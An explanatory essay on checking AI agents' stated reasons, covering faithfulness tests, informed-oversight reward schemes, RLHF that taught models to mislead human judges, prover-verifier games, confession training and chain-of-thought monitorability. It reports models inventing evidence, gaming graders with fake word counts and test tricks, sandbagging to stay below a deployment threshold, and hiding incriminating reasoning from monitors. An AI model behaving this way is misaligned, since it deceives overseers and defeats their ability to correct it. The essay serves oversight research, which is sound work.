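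In 26 of 30 attempts, the model Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers that a short program would produce. The program's inputs were called "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts. It had evidently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic, but a reader would not have guessed this from its confident explanation.

Fully investigating one decision costs about $1 to $2. For an agent that makes 50,000 decisions a day, investigating them all would cost at least $50,000 a day, but investigating a random sample of one in a thousand would cost $50 to $100. The method also requires someone to alter the situation and rerun it, which is easy for a proposal based on a written request and much harder if the agent's choice depended on a week of live network traffic.

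### Training models to explain themselves

Developers could also try to train models to report their reasons accurately. Nobody has a list of true reasons to train on, so developers have to decide what counts as an accurate report. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses one-word explanations that fit the model's behaviour better than the model's original explanations did. This format works for naming an influential part of a sentence but is too short to explain a change to a database.

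In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what parts of their own networks represent, how their internal states affect one another, and which words in a prompt influenced the output. The training answers came from existing methods for studying a network's internals, so the explanations can only be as reliable as those methods. With tens of thousands of examples, the models learned to answer new questions of these kinds. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was far more capable.

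Karvonen and colleagues instead used the measured effects of their prompt edits to train two models to predict whether a given edit would change each model's own behaviour. Both improved substantially, even on planted cues, which were not in the training. By contrast, they report that a method by Hase and Potts (2026) gained 35 percentage points on planted cues but only 2 on more general questions.

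After training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did, a stronger model that had only read the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues also trained two small models on data about each other, and each learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. This conflicts with Li and colleagues and Mayne and colleagues, who both found an advantage for self-explanation. The three studies used different tasks and models, so it is unclear how much a model can report about itself that an outsider could not work out. If the advantage is as small as these results suggest, an evaluator may learn nearly as much by asking another strong model why the agent acted as it did.

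Answering yes or no about a specified edit is also easier than volunteering a reason. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write full explanations, the larger model improved from 59% to 68% at recognising when a cue had influenced it, but the smaller one did not improve. On other behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak predictor models but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. An evaluator who rewarded explanations for sounding precise would make this worse.

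### Checking explanations against the network's internals

A model computes large sets of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. If researchers could identify the cause of an action from these activations, they could compare that cause with the stated reason without having to trust the agent.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for reading activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into features, each with a short label. A natural-language autoencoder describes the activations in sentences. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about them. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with up to five uses of one tool.

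None of the tools improved its predictions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with them, and neither did a version with prompts that another model had optimised overnight. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the odd behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference. For Gemma's mistake, the equivalent would be a tool that listed "names that suggest a range" and "wrong range" without linking them.

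The same kinds of tool have helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to hide a secret or an unusual goal. Karvonen and colleagues think a planted secret is easier to find because it shows up as a concept absent from the prompt. An ordinary bad reason usually involves something already in the prompt. The tools may therefore be better at revealing an agent's unexpected concern than at confirming that its stated reason is the real one.

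In these tests, the tools could only read activations. Researchers can also alter activations and see whether the behaviour changes, which gives more direct evidence of what caused it. Karvonen and colleagues excluded this method because it would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess, but a developer who wants to know why an agent acted has no reason to exclude it.

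### What developers say about written reasoning

Developers have been open about how little they can verify. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which says the company had no viable dedicated tests of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. Karvonen and colleagues note that in its reports on that model and on Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic used tools for reading activations on questions where nobody knows the right answer, such as whether a model was thinking about its grader without mentioning it in writing. Anthropic mostly hedges about how far to trust the results.

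A related property is monitorability, which is how well someone can detect what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought. A chain of thought can leave out some influences and still reveal a harmful plan, so a model can be fairly easy to monitor without being fully faithful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) states that monitorability has decreased since the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. The fuller report, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial".

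OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to avoid detection, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also found no sign of hidden messages in the chain of thought. It still concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that described the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents.

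Changes in how developers build models could weaken it further. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which can pass its work through the same layers several times before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people can no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. If reasoning moves out of the text, agents will still be able to write justifications and evaluators will still be able to check whether the stated reasons are good, but evaluators will have less evidence about whether those reasons are the real ones.

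## What happens when agents are trained on the scores

Training an agent on the scores shifts both its explanations and its actions towards whatever scores highest. A scoring rule that works on the current agent may therefore fail on the agent that training produces. Christiano analysed an early version of this problem in 2016, as part of his work on informed oversight.

### Paying the agent for information

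In his analysis, the agent outputs an action y together with an explanation z, and training maximises

B(x, y, z) + λ·Info(x, y, z)

B is the evaluator's score after reading the explanation, and Info measures how informative the explanation is about the action. The developers choose the number λ (lambda), which sets the weight of information relative to approval. *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* (William Saunders, 2017) explained the hope that the agent would always take good actions and also reveal whatever the evaluator needed to know about them.

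A variant of the plagiarism problem shows how this can fail. Suppose the agent must write an original essay using a library so large that the evaluator can look at only a small part of it. The agent can write something new, copy from the library and hide the sources, or copy and list the sources. The values of B and Info below are invented, and the totals are calculated from them.

| Essay | B | Info | Total at λ = 0.3 | Total at λ = 0.6 | Total at λ = 1.2 |
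|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Copied, sources hidden | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Copied, sources listed | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 |

The hidden copy scores highest when λ is below 0.6, and the copy with listed sources scores highest when λ is above 0.6. The original essay never scores highest, because it beats the hidden copy only if λ is above 1 and the listed copy only if λ is below about 0.56. An honest writer has little to reveal, so most of the reward for information goes to an agent that has done something worth revealing.

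Other values leave a workable range for λ. If the original writer could say more about how it built its argument, and so had an Info of 0.3, the original would win for any λ between 0.33 and 0.71. But the evaluator doesn't know where this range lies, because the limits depend on how well a hidden copy would score and how much a copier could reveal. The evaluator can't measure either without knowing which essays are copies. The limits also vary by task, so a single λ may work for some topics and not others. For example, if the library holds a better essay on some topic and the hidden copy scores 1.0 instead of 0.9, the lower limit doubles to 0.67.

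### Separate scores for the action and the explanation

Developers can avoid choosing λ by training the choice of action on B alone and the writing of the explanation on Info alone. If the agent has copied an essay, its explanation then lists the sources, because listing them earns an Info of 1.0 rather than 0. Since the explanation will reveal any copying, a copied essay scores 0.3 and an original one scores 0.8, so the agent learns to write the original.

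This works only if training on B doesn't change the explanations. In practice, one network usually writes both the essay and the explanation. Listing the sources lowers the essay's score by 0.6, so training for higher essay scores may also make the network less likely to list them. Using two separate networks would reduce this pressure, but the network that chooses actions could still learn to favour actions that the other can't explain. For example, it might copy from a book it had memorised, which would leave the explaining network with no record of a source.

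The developers could also ignore the explanation when scoring the essay. The agent would then lose nothing by admitting that it copied, but it would also have no reason to stop copying, because the copied essay would score 0.9 either way.

### An evaluator who remembers earlier explanations

Saunders proposed a way to get both candour and deterrence by letting the evaluator learn over time. The evaluator scores each action before reading its explanation, but using all earlier explanations. The agent also earns a reward for information, but only if the evaluator couldn't have worked it out from what they already knew.

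With λ = 0.5 and the values in the table, the first copied essay with listed sources earns 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, because the evaluator scores it before learning that it is a copy. The hidden copy earns 0.9 and the original 0.85. Once the evaluator knows the trick, a copy gets a B of 0.3 whether or not the agent lists the sources, and the list earns nothing because it no longer tells the evaluator anything new. The original essay is then the best choice. Each essay is a separate training episode, so revealing the trick doesn't reduce the agent's reward in the current episode, even though the trick will stop working in later ones.

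The evaluator has to learn something from the explanation that applies to a whole class of actions. An evaluator who learns how the agent picks books that nobody borrows and rewords each sentence knows what to look for in future essays, whereas one who learns only that the agent copied page 40 of a particular book can catch only later copying from that page. Saunders accepted that some deceptive actions may have no explanation that generalises, and that his proposal doesn't help with those.

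He also expected training to be much harder, because the agent earns a high reward for each kind of explanation only once, while reinforcement learning usually depends on repetition. An agent may also be able to use a deceptive strategy well before it can explain it, and during that time it is misaligned and the evaluator can't tell. This delay may be tolerable if the agent only writes essays, but an agent with access to a company's servers could do damage the first time it uses a trick, so developers would have to run this kind of training where actions have no lasting effects.

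### Rare checks with large penalties

Saunders's other proposal, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, doesn't rely on the agent's honesty. The evaluator needs only a method that has some chance, however small, of detecting a forbidden action. When the method detects one, the agent receives a penalty inversely proportional to the probability of detection. The principle comes from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a less certain punishment has to be more severe.

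Let p be the chance that a check exposes a copied essay, and let the penalty be 1/p. The expected reward for copying is then

(1 − p)·B − p·(1/p) = (1 − p)·B − 1

This is negative for any B up to 1. Suppose the library has 10,000 books, the agent copies from one of them, and the evaluator compares the essay with one book chosen at random. Then p is 0.0001, the penalty is 10,000, and the hidden copy has an expected reward of about 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The reward for the original essay is still 0.8. If the agent combines two books and the evaluator can notice only by picking the right pair, the penalty has to be about 50 million, because there are about 50 million possible pairs.

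The same method applies to the hash example in which the agent should output a random string rather than O(111s). The evaluator guesses s at random, computes O(111s) and compares it with the agent's string. If s has 20 binary digits, about one guess in a million is right, so a penalty of a million is enough.

Saunders assumed that the agent correctly understands how the reward works. An agent that learns only from its own rewards may never find out about the penalty. With p at 0.0001, an agent that copies 1,000 essays has a 90% chance of earning 0.9 every time without ever being caught. It would need about a million copied essays to estimate the average reward to within 0.1, because rare, enormous penalties make the average very unstable.

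The evaluator also has to know p. If they believe it is twenty times higher than it is, they set the penalty at 500, and copying has an expected reward of 0.85, which is more than an original essay earns. Saunders suggested using a deliberately low estimate of p, which keeps the deterrent but makes penalties larger than necessary. Large penalties do more harm when they are applied by mistake. If one original essay in 10,000 resembles a book closely enough to trigger the penalty, original essays lose as much on average as copies do.

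A cautious agent would therefore avoid popular subjects. In Saunders's example, the agent can write about Shakespeare or about an obscure blog post. Because so many people have written about Shakespeare, an essay on him is much more likely to resemble existing work by accident. The agent therefore chooses the blog post, even if the principal would value the Shakespeare essay more. Saunders also found that an agent unsure whether an action is forbidden has some incentive to choose actions that would be hard to detect if they were forbidden. He sketched a different penalty based on the probability that the action is forbidden, but calculating it requires knowing the chance of detection, which is hard to work out exactly.

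### Training on human approval

These proposals all try to stop an agent from gaining by misleading its evaluator. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured what happens without such protection in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers collect people's judgments of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those judgments, and then train the first model to get high scores from the second.

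The study used two tasks. In one, a small language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program. People judged 250 outputs per task from each model before and after training, without knowing which version they were seeing. The 35 people judging the answers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read. The ten programmers judging the code, all students, had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

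For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two sources of reward, one that predicted people's judgments of similar arguments and one that predicted general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a predictor. People in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests. This crude rule agreed with the human judges almost as well as the judges agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

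| Task and reward | Change in human approval, in points | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

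The models barely improved at either task. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than if they had guessed between the two answers.

According to the judges' feedback, the trained model defended wrong answers by cherry-picking or inventing evidence, and by making arguments that were consistent but untrue or that contained subtle causal errors. The trained programming model wrote less readable code and made fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Some of its faulty programs passed every test the judges wrote.

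In the reading task, the model's argument is a justification in the sense of Christiano's proposal, and training made it more convincing without making the answer better. But the judges never saw answers without arguments, so the study can't show how much of the harm the arguments caused. The judges also had only three minutes per passage, which made them depend heavily on the model. Evaluators with more time would probably have caught some of what the model made up.

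Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's activations. It did no better than chance on their models, although in earlier work it had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

### Provers and verifiers

OpenAI researchers published more encouraging results the same year. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check. They call a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to notice any error, which does not require the solution to be faithful.

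The problems were grade-school mathematics with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learned to estimate how likely a solution was to be correct. A larger model, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. It received the highest reward for convincing the verifier with a correct solution in the helpful role, or with a wrong solution in the sneaky role. The researchers then retrained the verifier on solutions from both roles and repeated this for several rounds, so each new verifier had been trained on the previous prover's most convincing wrong solutions.

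In the formal version of the game, let v be the verifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the solution is correct. One reward that meets the paper's conditions is 1 + v for a solution that fits the prover's role and 0 for one that doesn't. A helpful prover earns 0 for a wrong but perfectly convincing solution and 1 for a correct solution that the verifier rejects outright. Persuasion can't make up for a wrong answer, so there is no equivalent of λ that could be set incorrectly.

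Kirchner and colleagues define success by two conditions. *Completeness* means the helpful prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution past the verifier. They proved that, if the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, these conditions hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover responds as well as it can. Real networks are not guaranteed to find such an equilibrium, and in their experiments the researchers aimed only for a high rate of success on both conditions.

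When the researchers trained a prover only for correct answers, it became the most accurate, but people had trouble checking its solutions in limited time. Training against the verifier kept the solutions legible and raised accuracy, though by less than training for correctness alone. The researchers call this difference in accuracy a legibility tax, and it shrank in later rounds.

The human judges took no part in the training, but their accuracy changed in the same way as the small verifier's. As training went on, they became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky prover's. So the method produces both a clear explainer and a skilled deceiver, in this case from a single model that takes whichever role its prompt assigns.

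The main difference from Wen and colleagues' experiment is that Kirchner and colleagues also based the training reward on whether the answer was correct, so a wrong answer with a convincing argument could not earn the full reward. An evaluator who doesn't understand an agent's actions has no known answers to check them against. Developers could train an agent to write legible explanations on problems with known answers and hope that the habit carries over to other work. Kirchner and colleagues left training without known answers to future research.

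### Confessions

The modern form of separate objectives doesn't require a key. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer. The confession lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments. A separate model scores the confession for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model can admit to cheating without losing any reward it gained by cheating.

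The confession reward also differs from Christiano's Info. It rewards accuracy, not how much the agent has to reveal, so a writer who truthfully reports an original essay gets the same confession reward as a plagiarist who admits copying. If an accurate confession is worth 1, the totals are 1.8 for the original and 1.9 for the copy. The confession reward therefore adds no reason to copy, but the copy still has the higher total because its essay score is higher. OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

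To deter copying, developers have to use what they learn from the agent's confessions. They could use it to improve the evaluator, which would bring the method close to Saunders's evaluator who remembers. A confession would still carry no penalty in the episode where the agent makes it, but an agent that cared about what happens after the episode would have a reason not to confess.

The scoring model can be fooled, so OpenAI needs a reason to expect honesty. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn the confession reward. In their example, a model facing a hard programming problem has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so training favours the trick. A false denial in the confession might also succeed 50% of the time. But the model can instead show how it cheated,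 and if the scoring model accepts that more than 50% of the time, honesty earns more reward on average. The scoring model can also check one admitted fault more easily than it can search an answer for every possible fault.

OpenAI tested this argument with a scoring model that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The agent learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its actual length, and the scoring model often accepted the false counts. As training continued, the scoring model became worse at detecting failures in the letters. The same weak model also scored the agent's confessions, but the agent became more honest in them and by the end admitted nearly all of its failures.

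Counting words is a favourable case, because anyone can check the admission. For an opaque action, a false denial may be much harder to detect. If evaluators can't tell whether removing an account's permission closed a route into the system or opened one, they will accept a false report about as often as a true one. Suppose they accept 95% of both. An admission then scores higher on average than a false denial only if evaluators accept more than 95% of admissions. They may well do that, since people rarely doubt an admission, but accepting admissions too readily could teach an agent to admit to things it didn't do.

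On average, across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI counts this as a share of all cases, not just those where the model misbehaved. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those. OpenAI found that most failures came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. An agent that is wrong about what its action does will give an honest but mistaken report.

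Barak and colleagues compared the model's confessions before and after training with an improved version of the method. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but after bad behavior it made the model considerably more likely to name an instruction it had broken instead of saying it was unsure.

The exception was a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. The model read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, it appeared to confess less often. The researchers read the confessions and found that in most of the failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say it did so to stay below the limit.

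The confession's fixed format may also limit what it can reveal. Barak and colleagues note that a model might answer every question honestly but never mention a problem it wasn't asked about. In their tests, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the chain of thought, though confessions helped in some cases. Many of these tests were about whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, which a confession isn't designed to report. Confessions remained accurate when the model wrote no chain of thought, so they may still be useful if future models don't write down their reasoning.

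Because the method needs no answer key, OpenAI could add it to all of its reinforcement learning, not only to special safety exercises. But the published experiments were small, and OpenAI ran them on its own model. They also covered finished answers, whereas an evaluator deciding whether to allow an action would need the report before the action runs.

### Keeping the chain of thought from graders

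OpenAI trains models to write honest confessions but advises against letting automated graders read their chains of thought. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally a safety case, which is a full, evidence-based argument about the risks like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that the guidelines say automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade people or systems that monitor it.

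Suppose, as in Barak and colleagues' example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. If it writes in its chain of thought that it will recognise the tests and return the expected results, a grader that reads this can give the program 0. But a model that uses the trick without mentioning it still succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 10% for an honest attempt. Training would therefore favour cheating without mentioning it, and the developers would lose the warning in the chain of thought.

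A chain of thought is useful to a monitor largely because the model has not been rewarded for making it look good. A justification's value comes instead from claims the evaluator can check, and scoring those claims can improve them.

| Text | What developers would score | Effect on the score for the action | Main risk in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | Whether its claims hold and support the action | Raises or lowers it | The agent becomes more persuasive without acting better |
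| Confession | Whether the report is honest | None | The agent reports bad behaviour but continues it |
| Chain of thought | Nothing | None | Graders see it by accident, or other training changes it |

Under this rule, the grader can't read the reasoning, so it will miss cheating that shows up only there. Developers can still have a separate monitor read the reasoning and alert a person or pause the run, as OpenAI also recommends. The monitor puts some pressure on the model if developers keep changing the training until the alerts stop. But a few such changes influence the model much less than a grader that adjusts the reward in millions of episodes.

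Companies have broken this rule by accident. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, discusses OpenAI's discovery that graders could read the chains of thought of several of its models during some of their training. Redwood adds that Anthropic exposed the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for its models Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that this error went unnoticed for a long time, and that an earlier one had affected fewer episodes for Opus 4.6.

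OpenAI found no large effect. Access to the reasoning didn't measurably change the graders' scores, and OpenAI's measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant. Redwood mostly agreed, and said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. But it described how both checks could have missed the harm. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes. If the model mentioned a wish to gain power in 0.1% of those (15 per million episodes overall) and the grader marked it down, the model could learn never to mention such a wish, while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood put the chance that training had suppressed anything of this kind at perhaps 3%.

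Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to protect it. Redwood points out that training on outputs alone can also change the chain of thought, and that a model trained on text from earlier models may inherit their habits. Both effects could matter more than the accidental grading. The first effect is a particular concern for anyone who scores justifications, because an agent that learns to leave awkward facts out of its justifications may begin to leave them out of its reasoning too, even though no grader reads it.

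OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now uses safety cases and evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment. Developers who train agents on their justifications could use similar monitorability evaluations to look for this effect. They could train two copies of an agent, one with scored justifications and one without, give both the same opportunities to cheat, and compare how often each mentions the cheating in its chain of thought.
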